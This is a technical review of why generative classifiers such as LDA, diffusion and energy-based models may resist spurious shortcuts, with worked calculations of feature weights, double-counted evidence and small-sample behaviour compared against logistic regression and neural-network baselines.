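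Fetaya and colleagues showed the effect of irrelevant detail more directly by replacing the black backgrounds of handwritten digits with gray photographs from CIFAR10. The pixels that identify the digit did not change, but describing an image took 4.58 bits per value instead of 1.10. With the reweighted loss, the model still reached 98% accuracy, but it assigned blends of two different images a higher likelihood than real images. The researchers did not report a purely generative version for these backgrounds, so the experiment does not show how much irrelevant detail would lower accuracy without reweighting.

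Newer generative classifiers reduce the influence of fine detail. Li and colleagues use an encoder that reduces the number of values in each image 48-fold, so the diffusion model no longer has to model every pixel. Weighting all noise levels equally, as diffusion classifiers usually do, also reduces the influence of the lowest noise levels, where only fine detail is missing. But the background is still present in the compressed image and at high noise levels.

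*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes MDC, a diffusion classifier that uses a soft mask to give errors on the object more weight than errors elsewhere. This could help on Waterbirds, where the core feature is the object and the shortcut is the background. It would be less useful on CelebA, where hair color and the signs of gender both belong to the person in the foreground.

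### Counting the same cue many times

Even a feature that does predict the class can receive too much weight. Suppose the background agrees with the label 90% of the time and the classes are equally common. Seeing the background should then change the log odds by

ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats

Suppose that ten pixels all show the same background, so if one is water, they all are. A model that treats the pixels as independent within each class counts the same 2.2 nats of evidence ten times, for a total of 22. If the bird's appearance favors the other class by 4.6 nats, the correct decision is to choose the bird's class, but the model chooses the background's class with odds of more than 30 million to one. Three pixels would be enough to cause this error.

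A correct joint model counts the background only once. By the chain rule,

log p(s₁, …, s₁₀|y) = log p(s₁|y) + log p(s₂|s₁, y) + … + log p(s₁₀|s₁, …, s₉, y)

Given the first pixel, the model can predict the other nine with certainty under either class. Each of those nine contributes log 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood, so the difference of 2.2 nats between the classes comes entirely from the first pixel.

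A discriminative classifier can avoid double counting without modeling this dependence. If logistic regression gave each of the ten pixels a weight worth 2.2 nats, it would be wrong with extreme confidence on 10% of the training examples, which would make the loss high. Training would lower the weights until the ten pixels together contributed about 2.2 nats. Generative training does not make this correction, because its loss measures the accuracy of the probabilities for the pixels rather than for the label.

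If the model counts the bird's pixels separately too, the outcome depends on how many pixels each feature covers. The bird would need at least five separately counted pixels, at 4.6 nats each, to outweigh the ten background pixels. Double counting therefore favors features that cover a large area, as backgrounds usually do.

The model doesn't have to capture the dependence perfectly. Suppose k measurements follow a Gaussian distribution in each class, with the same difference in means between the classes and a correlation of r between every pair. Together they are worth as much as

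k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent measurements. With k = 10 and r = 0.9, this is 1.1. A model that assumes r = 0 counts them as ten and overstates the evidence by a factor of nine. If the model estimates r as 0.7, it counts them as 1.4, which is only about 25% too much. Most of the problem disappears once the model represents most of the dependence. Li and colleagues use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead of naive Bayes in their Gaussian experiments, partly because naive Bayes treats each feature separately while LDA estimates the correlations between them.

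How well a deep generative model avoids double counting depends on its design. An autoregressive model follows the chain rule, so it counts a repeated cue once if it has learned to predict the later occurrences from the first. A VAE's decoder treats the pixels as independent given the latent code, so the code has to represent whatever the pixels have in common. The basic flow classifier models each class as a Gaussian with independent dimensions, so the network has to transform the image until that assumption fits. Fetaya and colleagues tried a more flexible version that reserves a small part of the latent space for the class and lets the rest depend on it. It reached 84.0% on CIFAR10, versus 83.2% for the reweighted model, so this change alone made little difference.

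In a diffusion model, how many times the background counts as evidence depends on how the noise levels are weighted. With heavy noise, knowing the label helps the network predict all ten background pixels, so the correct label's advantage is about ten times as large as with one pixel. With less noise, the ten pixels together soon reveal the background, and the label adds nothing. In an exact likelihood, these two effects balance and the background counts once. Weighting all noise levels equally does not guarantee this balance, so a diffusion classifier may still rely too heavily on a cue that covers much of the image, even if its noise predictions are perfect.

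### Hybrids of generative and discriminative training

Reweighting the loss is one way to combine the two kinds of training. Another is the joint energy-based model (JEM), which uses the outputs of an ordinary classifier to define a generative model as well. If f_y(x) is the network's score for class y, then

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))
p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to one. It requires too much computation to calculate, so every training update needs approximate samples from the model. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) calls this sampling a bottleneck and notes that JEMs generate worse images than dedicated generative models. It proposes a single flow that both generates and classifies, so both operations use the same joint distribution.

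*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) used JEMs to vary the objective while keeping the architecture and data fixed. The team trained eleven models with different mixtures of log p(y|x) and log p(x), rescaling the two terms so that neither dominated the gradients. One test used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Models trained with more weight on log p(x) classified by shape more often. The best hybrids chose the shape in nearly 70% of cases, compared with about 96% for people. Chang Ortega and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one Li and colleagues give for robustness to shortcuts: local texture is enough to predict the label, but a model of the whole image also has to account for the shape.

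The image regions that influenced the classification also matched the regions people had marked as informative most closely when the generative term had a weight of 0.3, and the match was worse at both extremes. But the study's most generative model learned only p(x), without labels, so it was not a generative classifier that compares p(x|y) across classes. The six benchmarks also measure similarity to human vision, and none measures worst-group accuracy under a spurious correlation.

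A JEM can learn p(x) without changing how it classifies. Suppose its scores for "waterbird" and "landbird" are 3 and 1, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores makes the image about 148 times as probable relative to images whose scores stay the same, but the probability of "waterbird" is still 0.88. The network could therefore improve its model of the image by raising both scores together, while the shortcut still determines the difference between them. The model in the CivilComments experiment could likewise learn p(x) without changing how it classified, and learning to predict the text before the label did not improve its worst-group accuracy.

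The evidence for hybrids also mostly concerns other kinds of robustness. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) lists the reported benefits of joint training as better-calibrated probabilities, detection of unusual inputs and resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes to an input designed to cause errors). Li and colleagues note that in earlier studies, resistance to such attacks did not carry over to distribution shift.

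Adding a discriminative term could make the model rely on the shortcut again, because using the spurious feature is often the quickest way to lower that term. Chroma-VAE avoids this by using its first discriminative classifier only to make z₁ encode the shortcut, then discarding both the classifier and z₁.

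## The Gaussian model: how much weight each feature receives

In a diffusion or language model, no single number measures how much the classifier relies on the background compared with the bird. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, so Li and colleagues also compared generative and discriminative training using a linear classifier of each kind, in simulations with limited training data. The calculations below, which are not theirs, use the same definition of the data to find the weights that the two classifiers approach as the training set grows without limit.

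### The data

There are two equally common classes, y = −1 and y = +1. Every example has a core feature c, a spurious feature s and a large number of noise features:

c ~ N(y, σ²)
s = yB with probability ρ, and −yB otherwise
each noise feature ~ N(0, σ_noise²)

N(m, v) stands for a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. Within a class, the features are independent of one another.

In Waterbirds, c corresponds to how much the bird looks like a waterbird, s to whether the background is water or land, and the noise features to details such as the pattern of the leaves. The standard deviation σ controls how much birds of the same type differ, and B is the scale of the spurious feature. Li and colleagues set ρ = 0.9, so the background doesn't match the label in 10% of the examples, which form the minority groups.

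In the main setting, σ = 0.15, so a core value has the wrong sign only if it lies more than 6.7 standard deviations from its mean, which happens about once in 76 billion examples. A classifier could use only the core feature and make almost no mistakes. A repeat of the simulation uses σ = 0.6, where 4.8% of core values have the wrong sign.

### Why LDA and logistic regression

The generative classifier in the comparison is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean, μ₊ or μ₋, and a covariance matrix Σ that both classes share. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each feature within a class and the covariances between features. For equally common classes, the log odds are

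log [ p(x|y=+1) / p(x|y=−1) ] = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ (μ₊ + μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Each Gaussian density contains squares of the features, but these cancel because Σ is the same for both classes. What remains is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Logistic regression, the discriminative classifier, also models the log odds as a weighted sum plus a constant. The two classifiers can represent the same decision rules, so they differ only in how they set the weights. LDA estimates the class means and the covariance matrix from the inputs, then uses the formula to compute the weights. Logistic regression fits the weights directly to best predict the labels, and it does not need Gaussian features. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are sufficient for linear log odds but not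 necessary.

Efron (1975) calculated that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as LDA when the classes are Gaussian, so it needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to reach the same precision. LDA can lose this advantage when the classes are not Gaussian. *Comparison of Linear Methods for Classification* notes that LDA can do poorly if the data contain extreme outliers, and that logistic regression resists them better.

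Li and colleagues chose LDA over naive Bayes because rotating the whole dataset doesn't change LDA's predictions, even though naive Bayes would have made the theory easier. Naive Bayes would have had an unfair advantage in the simulations because it assumes that features are independent within each class, which is true of the simulated data, whereas LDA has to estimate the correlations between features.

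### The weights with unlimited data

With unlimited data, LDA's estimates of the means and the covariance matrix are exact. All the covariances between different features are zero, so Σ⁻¹ only divides each mean difference by that feature's variance. *Gene ranking and biomarker discovery under correlation* (2009) calls this special case diagonal discriminant analysis. The weight of each feature is then

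weight = (difference between the class means) / (variance within a class)

The core feature has class means +1 and −1 and variance σ². The spurious feature has mean 0.9 × B + 0.1 × (−B) = 0.8B in class +1 and −0.8B in class −1. The square of the spurious feature is always B², so its variance within a class is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². The noise features have the same mean in both classes.

| Feature | Mean difference | Variance within a class | LDA weight |
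|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2 | σ² | 2/σ² |
| Spurious | 1.6B | 0.36B² | 4.44/B |
| Each noise feature | 0 | σ_noise² | 0 |

The constant in the formula is zero because the two class means are mirror images of each other.

A feature's contribution to the log odds is its weight multiplied by its value. The spurious feature is always B or −B, and its weight falls from 4.44 to 0.444 when B rises from 1 to 10, so it contributes +4.44 or −4.44 whatever B is. Puli and colleagues showed that a large B can make gradient descent more likely to learn a shortcut, but the size of B does not change LDA's predictions in this limit.

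The correct contribution is smaller, ln 9 = 2.20, because the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, as the background does in the ten-pixel example.

For the core feature, the correct contribution is (2/σ²)·c, exactly as in LDA, because the core feature really is Gaussian. The correct log odds are therefore

log [ p(y=+1|x) / p(y=−1|x) ] = (2/σ²)·c + (2.20/B)·s

This rule is also a weighted sum of the features, so logistic regression can represent it and, with enough data, learns these weights. LDA can represent the same rule but gives the spurious feature about twice as much weight.

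Logistic regression can need an enormous number of examples to learn the correct weights. At σ = 0.15, a linear boundary perfectly separates any training set of realistic size, so logistic regression tends to the max-margin solution instead of the correct log odds. At σ = 0.6, the classes overlap, so a training set with many more examples than features is not separable, and the weights settle near the correct ones.

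### Why LDA overstates the spurious feature

LDA treats the spurious feature as a Gaussian, although it only ever takes two values. In class +1, this Gaussian has a mean of 0.8B and a standard deviation of 0.6B. The value −B is 1.8B below the mean, or three standard deviations, which would be very unusual for a Gaussian. In class −1, the same value is only a third of a standard deviation from the mean. The difference between the two log densities is

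½ × (3² − (1/3)²) = 4.44

LDA estimates that a land background is e^4.44 ≈ 85 times as probable for a landbird as for a waterbird, but the actual ratio is nine. If the background were the only evidence, LDA would assign a probability of 98.8% to a prediction that is right 90% of the time.

More data does not correct this, because LDA fits its parameters to the inputs. To reduce the spurious contribution to 2.20 without moving the class means, LDA would have to estimate the variance as 0.73B² instead of 0.36B². With the background as the only feature, this would raise the average log-probability of the correct label by about 0.13 nats. But it would lower the average log-likelihood of the background by about 0.10 nats, so generative training doesn't make this change.

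*Logit versus Discriminant Analysis* (Lo, 1986) uses this kind of disagreement to test LDA's assumptions statistically. If the assumptions hold, LDA and logistic regression approach the same weights as the data grow, so a clear difference between their estimates is evidence against the assumptions. Here the two methods agree on the core weight but differ by a factor of two on the spurious weight.

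LDA is especially poorly suited to two-valued features. *Logistic Regression and Linear Discriminant Analyses in Evaluating Factors Associated with Asthma* (Antonogeorgos, Panagiotakos and colleagues, 2009) summarizes simulations by Pohar and colleagues in which LDA was preferable for Gaussian features and usually also for features divided into categories. Logistic regression did better only when there were two or three categories. In the paper's own data on 700 children in Athens, where the predictors met LDA's assumptions, the two methods gave similar results. LDA classified 77.4% of the children correctly, and logistic regression classified 79.2% correctly.

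A generative classifier with a better model of the spurious feature would not make this error. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (Lakkapragada, 2026) replaces LDA's Gaussian with other distributions and allows a different one for each feature. The appropriate distribution for a two-valued feature is the Bernoulli, whose only parameter is the probability of one of the values. Fitting it to each class gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so by Bayes' rule the feature contributes exactly ln 9. With a Gaussian for the core feature and a Bernoulli for the spurious one, the generative classifier learns the same rule as logistic regression.

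The doubling therefore comes from the Gaussian assumption rather than from generative training in general. Diffusion and language models can represent far more complicated distributions, so we have no reason to expect the same factor of two from them. A perfect generative model would still use the spurious feature, with the correct contribution of 2.20.

Lakkapragada's simulations also show that a classifier can give wrong probabilities without making more mistakes. On data from a Weibull distribution, which is not Gaussian, LDA and the correct generative model both had 87.2% accuracy. But LDA's expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 4.45%, compared with 1.71% for the correct model. The gap did not shrink as the training set grew to 10,000 examples. Exaggerating a feature's weight makes the classifier overconfident but need not change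 its answers when only that feature matters. If two features disagree, however, the answer depends on which contributes more, so exaggerating one contribution can reverse it.

### How the result depends on the core feature

A typical core value is +1 or −1, so it contributes 2/σ² to the log odds in favor of the correct class. At σ = 0.15, this is 88.9. The spurious contribution is 4.44 under LDA and 2.20 under the correct rule, and neither is large enough to matter. For a minority example in class +1, LDA makes a mistake only if

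88.9c − 4.44 < 0

which means a core value below 0.05. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so this happens to about one minority example in 8 billion.

Li and colleagues' simulation results are consistent with this. At σ = 0.15, LDA had almost the same accuracy on the majority and minority groups, and its spurious weight was tiny compared with its core weight after as few as 16 training examples. They infer from the similar accuracies that LDA does not use the spurious feature at all. According to the formula, LDA does use it, and gives it twice the correct weight, but the core feature is strong enough to decide almost every example.

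At σ = 0.6, a typical core value contributes only 5.56. LDA now misclassifies a minority example in class +1 if

5.56c − 4.44 < 0

or when its core value is below 0.8. This is only a third of a standard deviation below the average, so it happens to about 37% of minority examples. Under the correct log odds, the core value has to be below 0.40. A rule that uses only the core feature fails when the value is below zero.

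| Rule at σ = 0.6 | Error on majority groups | Error on minority groups | Average ID error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.1% | 36.9% | 3.8% |
| Correct log odds | 1.0% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| Core feature only | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The correct log odds give the lowest possible error on data from the training distribution, partly by using the spurious feature. Using this feature cuts the majority error from 4.8% to 1.0% but triples the minority error. The average error still falls because the majority groups contain nine times as many examples. LDA lowers the majority error by another 0.9 points but raises the minority error by 21 points, so its average error is higher than that of the correct rule.

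When Li and colleagues increased σ to 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and on the minority groups. The calculation agrees with the direction of this result but can explain only part of it, because it assumes unlimited data. Their simulations also covered small training sets, in which estimation errors affect both classifiers.

They suggest that the variance of the core feature is the main reason the classifiers differ. The formulas partly support this, since raising σ from 0.15 to 0.6 divides the core weight by 16 and leaves the spurious weight unchanged. But this effect is not specific to LDA, because the correct log odds change in the same way, and so does logistic regression with enough data. In this limit, LDA depends on the spurious feature more than the correct rule does at every σ. Its clear lead at σ = 0.15 must arise because logistic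 regression still gives the spurious feature considerable weight when data is limited.

### How the result depends on the spurious correlation

For a general ρ above 0.5, the class means of the spurious feature are ±(2ρ − 1)B and its variance within a class is 4ρ(1 − ρ)B². The two contributions are then

LDA: (2ρ − 1) / (2ρ(1 − ρ))
correct: ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The contributions are nearly equal when the correlation is weak, but LDA's grows much faster as ρ approaches 1. LDA misclassifies half of the minority examples when its spurious contribution equals 2/σ², the contribution of a typical core value. The last two columns of the table give the σ at which this happens and how accurate the core feature alone would be at that σ.

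| ρ | LDA contribution | Correct contribution | σ at which LDA gets half the minority wrong | Accuracy of the core feature alone at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 2.19 | 67.6% |
| 0.80 | 1.88 | 1.39 | 1.03 | 83.4% |
| 0.90 | 4.44 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 93.2% |
| 0.95 | 9.47 | 2.94 | 0.46 | 98.5% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 4.60 | 0.20 | 99.99997% |

The growth comes from the shrinking variance. As exceptions become rarer, the spurious feature varies less within each class, so the remaining exceptions become more extreme outliers under the Gaussian. A minority value lies 3 standard deviations from its class mean at ρ = 0.9 and almost 10 at ρ = 0.99.

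Even at σ = 0.15, where the core feature is practically perfect, LDA fails if the spurious correlation is strong enough. Once ρ passes about 0.994, the spurious feature's contribution in LDA exceeds the core feature's 88.9, and LDA misclassifies more than half of the examples in the minority groups. Under the correct rule, the spurious feature would contribute only about 5.2, so that rule would still make almost no mistakes. LDA's resistance to the shortcut in the main simulation therefore depends on ρ = 0.9 as well as on the small σ.

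### What "consistently predictive" means

Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers prefer "consistently predictive" features, which they describe as those that agree with the true label as often as possible. This is roughly true of LDA. But LDA compares the difference between the class means with the variance within a class, which can rank two features differently from how often they agree with the label.

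Suppose σ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9. The core feature alone would give the right answer 92.3% of the time, and the spurious feature 90%. But a typical core value contributes 2/0.49 = 4.08 to LDA's score, less than the 4.44 from the spurious feature, so LDA gets about 55% of the minority examples wrong. The correct rule gets about 25% wrong.

They also describe the preference as a bias towards low-variance features. More precisely, the preference is for features whose variance is low relative to the square of the difference between their class means. Variance alone cannot determine the preference, because measuring a feature in different units changes its variance without changing LDA's predictions. For example, if B doubles, the variance of the spurious feature quadruples, but its contribution is still 4.44.

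Their intuitive explanation has a similar gap. They suggest that a generative classifier gives less weight to a feature whose learned probability under the correct class is low compared with that of other features. But the weight depends only on how the feature's density differs between the classes. A noise feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a very high probability density, about 40, near its mean, yet it receives no weight because its density is the same under both classes.

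Li and colleagues connect this preference to robustness by assuming that the core feature is "by definition" the most consistently predictive one. However, a core feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same under the shift, and that relation can be weak. In the version of Colored MNIST that Yang and colleagues used, the shape of the digit agrees with the training label 75% of the time and the color 90% of the time. If both were two-valued features in the Gaussian model, LDA would give the shape a contribution of 1.33 and the color 4.44. The correct contributions would be 1.10 and 2.20. With either set of contributions, the classifier would follow the color whenever the two features disagreed, although the shape is the one that still works after the shift.

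## Small samples, noise and which classifier wins

With a precise core feature, LDA has an advantage over logistic regression only when data are limited. This is mainly because logistic regression can use the noise features to memorize a small training set.

### The simulation with limited data

Li and colleagues gave each example 1,026 features: the core feature, the spurious feature and 1,024 noise features with a variance of 0.36. They trained both classifiers on 16 to 4,096 examples and repeated the simulation with 25 random seeds. At σ = 0.15, the two classifiers had roughly the same ID accuracy. LDA did almost as well on the minority groups as on the majority groups, while logistic regression did much worse on the minority groups.

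The learned weights show the same difference. For LDA, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight was close to zero with only 16 examples. For logistic regression, it stayed substantial until the training set had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features. Li and colleagues conclude that logistic regression reached good in-distribution accuracy only by using the spurious feature.

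### How noise pushes logistic regression toward the shortcut

An approximate calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why. Suppose there are 32 training examples, B = 1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of them. A linear boundary can perfectly separate this few examples, so logistic regression approaches the max-margin solution.

The squares of one example's noise values add up to about 1,024 × 0.36 = 369. Giving all 32 examples a margin of 1 through noise alone, the way Puli and colleagues' linear model memorized its minority examples, takes a squared weight norm of only

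32/369 = 0.087

Using the core feature alone would require a squared norm of about 2, because the hardest of the 32 examples typically has a core value of about 0.7.

The max-margin solution therefore relies mostly on noise, with a weight of about 0.076 on the core feature and about 0.059 on the spurious one. These weights are nearly proportional to each feature's average agreement with the label, which is 1 for the core feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the spurious one.

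On new examples, the memorized noise only adds random error to the score, with a standard deviation of about 0.155. The core feature typically contributes 0.076, which on its own would give 69% accuracy. The spurious feature adds 0.059 for majority examples and subtracts the same amount for minority examples. Accuracy is about 81% on the majority and 54% on the minority, or 78% on average. The shortcut raises ID accuracy by nine points, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion.

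Memorizing the examples takes a smaller squared norm when the noise is larger. With a variance of 0.01, separating the 32 examples through noise alone takes a squared norm of about 3.1, which is more than using the core feature takes. With a variance of 1, separating them through noise takes only 0.03. Li and colleagues repeated the simulation with these two variances and also found that the max-margin classifier overfit more easily when the noise was larger.

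### Fitting LDA with fewer examples than features

LDA has a different problem because its weights, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), depend on the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. With 1,026 features, Σ has 526,851 distinct entries to estimate. Once the two class means are subtracted, 32 examples vary in only 30 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 996, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

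*Optimal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis* (Kolar and Liu, 2013) cites a 2004 proof by Bickel and Levina that classical LDA can become no better than random guessing when the number of features grows too fast relative to the number of examples. The usual remedies assume that most of the covariances, mean differences or final weights are zero.

LDA did well with 16 examples and 1,026 features, but Li and colleagues do not state how they dealt with the missing inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. *Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes three solvers, two of which allow shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix toward a simpler one. The choice of solver and shrinkage can change the result completely.

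One option is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the examples vary. In this simulation, the noise features give all 30 directions nearly the same variance. Dividing by these variances therefore no longer favors the features that vary little within a class. Instead, a feature's weight is roughly proportional to its mean difference times its variance:

core: 2 × 0.0225 = 0.045
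spurious: 1.6 × 0.36 = 0.576

The spurious feature gets almost 13 times as much weight as the core feature, and the noise outweighs both. ID accuracy is about 52%, close to the chance level in Bickel and Levina's result.

The result is very different if the software first divides each feature by its standard deviation within the classes. Every feature then has a variance of 1, so it makes no difference whether the method multiplies or divides by it. Converted back to the original units, the expected weights are proportional to 88.9 for the core feature and 4.44 for the spurious one, the same as with unlimited data. The table compares the approximate accuracies for 32 examples:

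| Classifier | σ | Majority | Minority | ID average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (max-margin) | 0.15 | 81% | 54% | 78% |
| LDA, pseudo-inverse | 0.15 | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| LDA, rescaled features, pseudo-inverse | 0.15 | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| Logistic regression (max-margin) | 0.6 | 80% | 54% | 77% |
| LDA, rescaled features, pseudo-inverse | 0.6 | 56% | 51% | 55% |

LDA with rescaled features matches the pattern that Li and colleagues report. Its ID accuracy is similar to that of logistic regression, with almost no gap between groups and a tiny spurious weight. At σ = 0.6, it does worse than logistic regression on both measures, as they found. They may have used another method with similar results, but plain LDA with a pseudo-inverse would not have produced this pattern.

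The calculation also explains why LDA's accuracy drops so much when the core feature varies more. At σ = 0.15, the core feature's class means are 2/0.15 = 13.3 standard deviations apart. With 32 examples, each noise feature's class means differ by about 0.35 standard deviations by chance, and over 1,024 noise features these differences combine to 0.35 × √1,024, or about 11.3. The core feature's separation is larger than this at σ = 0.15, but at σ = 0.6 it is only 3.3, so the noise outweighs it in LDA. Logistic regression is hardly affected, because its core weight depends mainly on the average core value, which is still 1.

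If LDA's success depends on rescaling, "generative training" is too broad an explanation for it. Li and colleagues chose LDA because rotating the data leaves its predictions unchanged, and rescaling each feature separately gives up that property. But the advantage would still come from something generative, the variance within each class, which a model of p(x|y) has to estimate and logistic regression does not. Dividing by the standard deviation across all classes would not help, because it is about 1 for both the core and the spurious feature.

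### The phase diagrams

To find out when each classifier does better, Li and colleagues trained both on many versions of the data, each with 32 examples and 1,024 features. They plotted the results in what they call generalization phase diagrams, with the scale B of the spurious feature on one axis and the noise variance on the other. Each diagram uses a different σ, and each point shows which classifier has the higher ID accuracy and which has the higher OOD accuracy.

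They describe four possible regions:

- LDA is better both ID and OOD. This usually happens when the noise is large, because logistic regression overfits to it.
- Logistic regression is better both ID and OOD. This happens when the noise is small.
- Logistic regression is better ID, and LDA is better OOD. This takes moderate noise and a spurious feature strong enough to give logistic regression good ID accuracy.
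- LDA is better ID, and logistic regression is better OOD. This is extremely rare.

The same approximation as before reproduces the first three. The table uses σ = 0.15 and assumes that LDA rescales the features. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then minority accuracy:

| B | Noise variance | Logistic regression | LDA | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | over 99% / over 99% | 81% / 79% | Logistic regression on both |
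| 0 | 0.25 | 76% / 76% | 80% / 80% | LDA on both |
| 1 | 0.25 | 86% / 57% | 81% / 79% | Logistic regression ID, LDA OOD |
| 3 | 0.25 | 90% / under 1% | 81% / 79% | Logistic regression ID, LDA OOD |
| 1 | 1.00 | 61% / 51% | 81% / 79% | LDA on both |

LDA's accuracy barely changes from row to row, because rescaling removes the effect of both B and the noise variance. This suggests that the regions within one diagram mainly show where logistic regression succeeds and fails. In the fourth row, logistic regression relies almost entirely on the shortcut, so it is right on nearly every majority example and wrong on nearly every minority example.

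Li and colleagues note that B and the noise variance have no upper limit, and that generative classifiers should do comparatively better as either one grows. This doesn't show that most real datasets fall in the region of the diagram that favors generative classifiers. As σ increases from one plot to the next, the core feature becomes less reliable and LDA uses the spurious and noise features more. Li and colleagues stress that neither kind of classifier is better everywhere.

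### Placing real datasets on the map

Li and colleagues assign their five benchmarks to these regions. They put Waterbirds and FMoW where the generative classifier is better both ID and OOD, and CelebA and CivilComments where the discriminative classifier is better ID and the generative one is better OOD. They put Camelyon17 on the border between these two regions because they consider the classifiers' ID accuracies similar.

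Li and colleagues made these assignments after seeing which classifier did better on each benchmark, so the assignments don't test the theory. Any dataset would have fitted one of the four regions, because together they cover every outcome except a tie. Testing the theory would require estimating the noise, the strength of the shortcut and the reliability of the core feature first, and then predicting the winner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that B and the noise variance are hard to map onto real images or text. It would be easier to change a dataset in a known way, for example by adding irrelevant detail to the photographs in Waterbirds, and predict how the comparison would change.

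Similar results can also have different causes. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's low ID accuracy may be partly due to the missing class prior. If so, the dataset falls in its region for a reason unrelated to noise or the shortcut.

### Older theory about sample size

*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) traces the comparison between generative and discriminative classifiers to Efron's 1975 analysis of LDA and logistic regression. Efron found that logistic regression needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples as LDA, which is generative, but his result assumes Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and far more examples than features. The simulation breaks both assumptions because the spurious feature takes only two values and the smaller training sets have far fewer examples than features.

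Ng and Jordan's result from 2001 concerns naive Bayes. With d features, naive Bayes needs a number of examples on the order of log d to come close to its own limiting error, while logistic regression needs a number on the order of d. The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each feature separately. Suppose the features have two values, and the classifier needs the frequency of every feature in a class to within 0.1, with 95% confidence for all of them together. A standard bound shows that the following number of examples from that class is enough:

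n = ln(2d/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²)

This is about 530 for 1,026 features and about 760 for a hundred times as many.

But accurate estimates do not guarantee an accurate classifier. Ng and Jordan must also assume that few inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where small errors could change the predicted class. Their result also does not extend to LDA, which estimates the covariances between features as well as each feature's frequencies or means.

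In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng and colleagues analyzed the logistic loss, which people use in practice, instead of the error rate. They extended the theory to more than two classes and found the same contrast between log d and d. Their generative classifier is also naive Bayes.

None of these results concerns shifted data, and the limiting classifier may depend on a shortcut. For instance, LDA misclassifies 37% of minority examples with unlimited data and σ = 0.6, so reaching that limit with fewer examples would not make it more robust.

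### A controlled comparison with neural networks

Kasa and colleagues object to comparing LDA with logistic regression. LDA computes its weights from a formula that is ideal when the data match its assumptions. Logistic regression finds its weights step by step, and can end up with a poor boundary when there are many features and few examples. A difference in their performance could therefore come from how they estimate the weights rather than from what they are trained to model.

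The objection is only partly right, because the two-valued spurious feature violates LDA's assumptions and the max-margin solution does not result from incomplete training. But the effect of rescaling supports the objection, because the same LDA model can do well or fail completely depending on how the software estimates its weights.

They therefore trained two neural networks by gradient descent on similar data. The discriminative one was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that predicts the label from all the features. The generative one was a MADE, a network that predicts each feature from the class and the features before it:

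log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log N(xᵢ; mᵢ, vᵢ)

Here the network computes the mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ of each Gaussian from y and x₁ to xᵢ₋₁.

In the main setting, with two noise features, the MLP had 17,410 parameters and MADE had 18,440. Both had two hidden layers of 128 units and the same optimizer, batch size and early-stopping rule. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Kasa and colleagues also varied the network size, the amount of data, the mean of the core feature and the number of noise features, using five random seeds.

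The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature. MADE learned curved, distorted contours that favored the majority groups, and failed completely when Kasa and colleagues removed the spurious feature from the test data. The MLP had higher overall and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large training sets. As the number of noise features grew, MADE's performance fell almost to chance, while the MLP's declined only slightly.

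Kasa and colleagues then repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The discriminative transformer predicted the label from all the features at once. The generative one predicted the features in order, again with a Gaussian for each. The discriminative transformer had consistently higher worst-group accuracy. The two models differ in more than their training objective, because the generative transformer predicts each feature from only the earlier ones.

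### What the neural networks could not represent

These experiments control the number of parameters, but not whether the generative model can represent the data. In class +1, the spurious feature has two peaks on opposite sides of zero, one with 90% of the examples and the other with 10%. MADE has to cover both peaks with a single Gaussian. The features before the spurious one cannot help, because within a class they don't indicate which peak an example belongs to. The generative transformer has the same limitation.

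If the peaks are narrow, the best single Gaussian is the one LDA fits, and under it the spurious feature contributes 4.44 nats of evidence instead of the correct 2.20. This could explain why more data did not fully remove MADE's reliance on the shortcut. A network that outputs a mixture of two Gaussians for each feature could represent both peaks and weight the spurious feature correctly.

The single Gaussian cannot be the whole explanation, because LDA has the same limitation and still did well in the simulation with σ = 0.15. MADE also seems to have fitted the core feature badly. When Kasa and colleagues made the core feature less variable relative to the spurious one, the MLP improved but MADE hardly changed. A well-fitted Gaussian model should have improved a lot, as LDA does when σ falls from 0.6 to 0.15.

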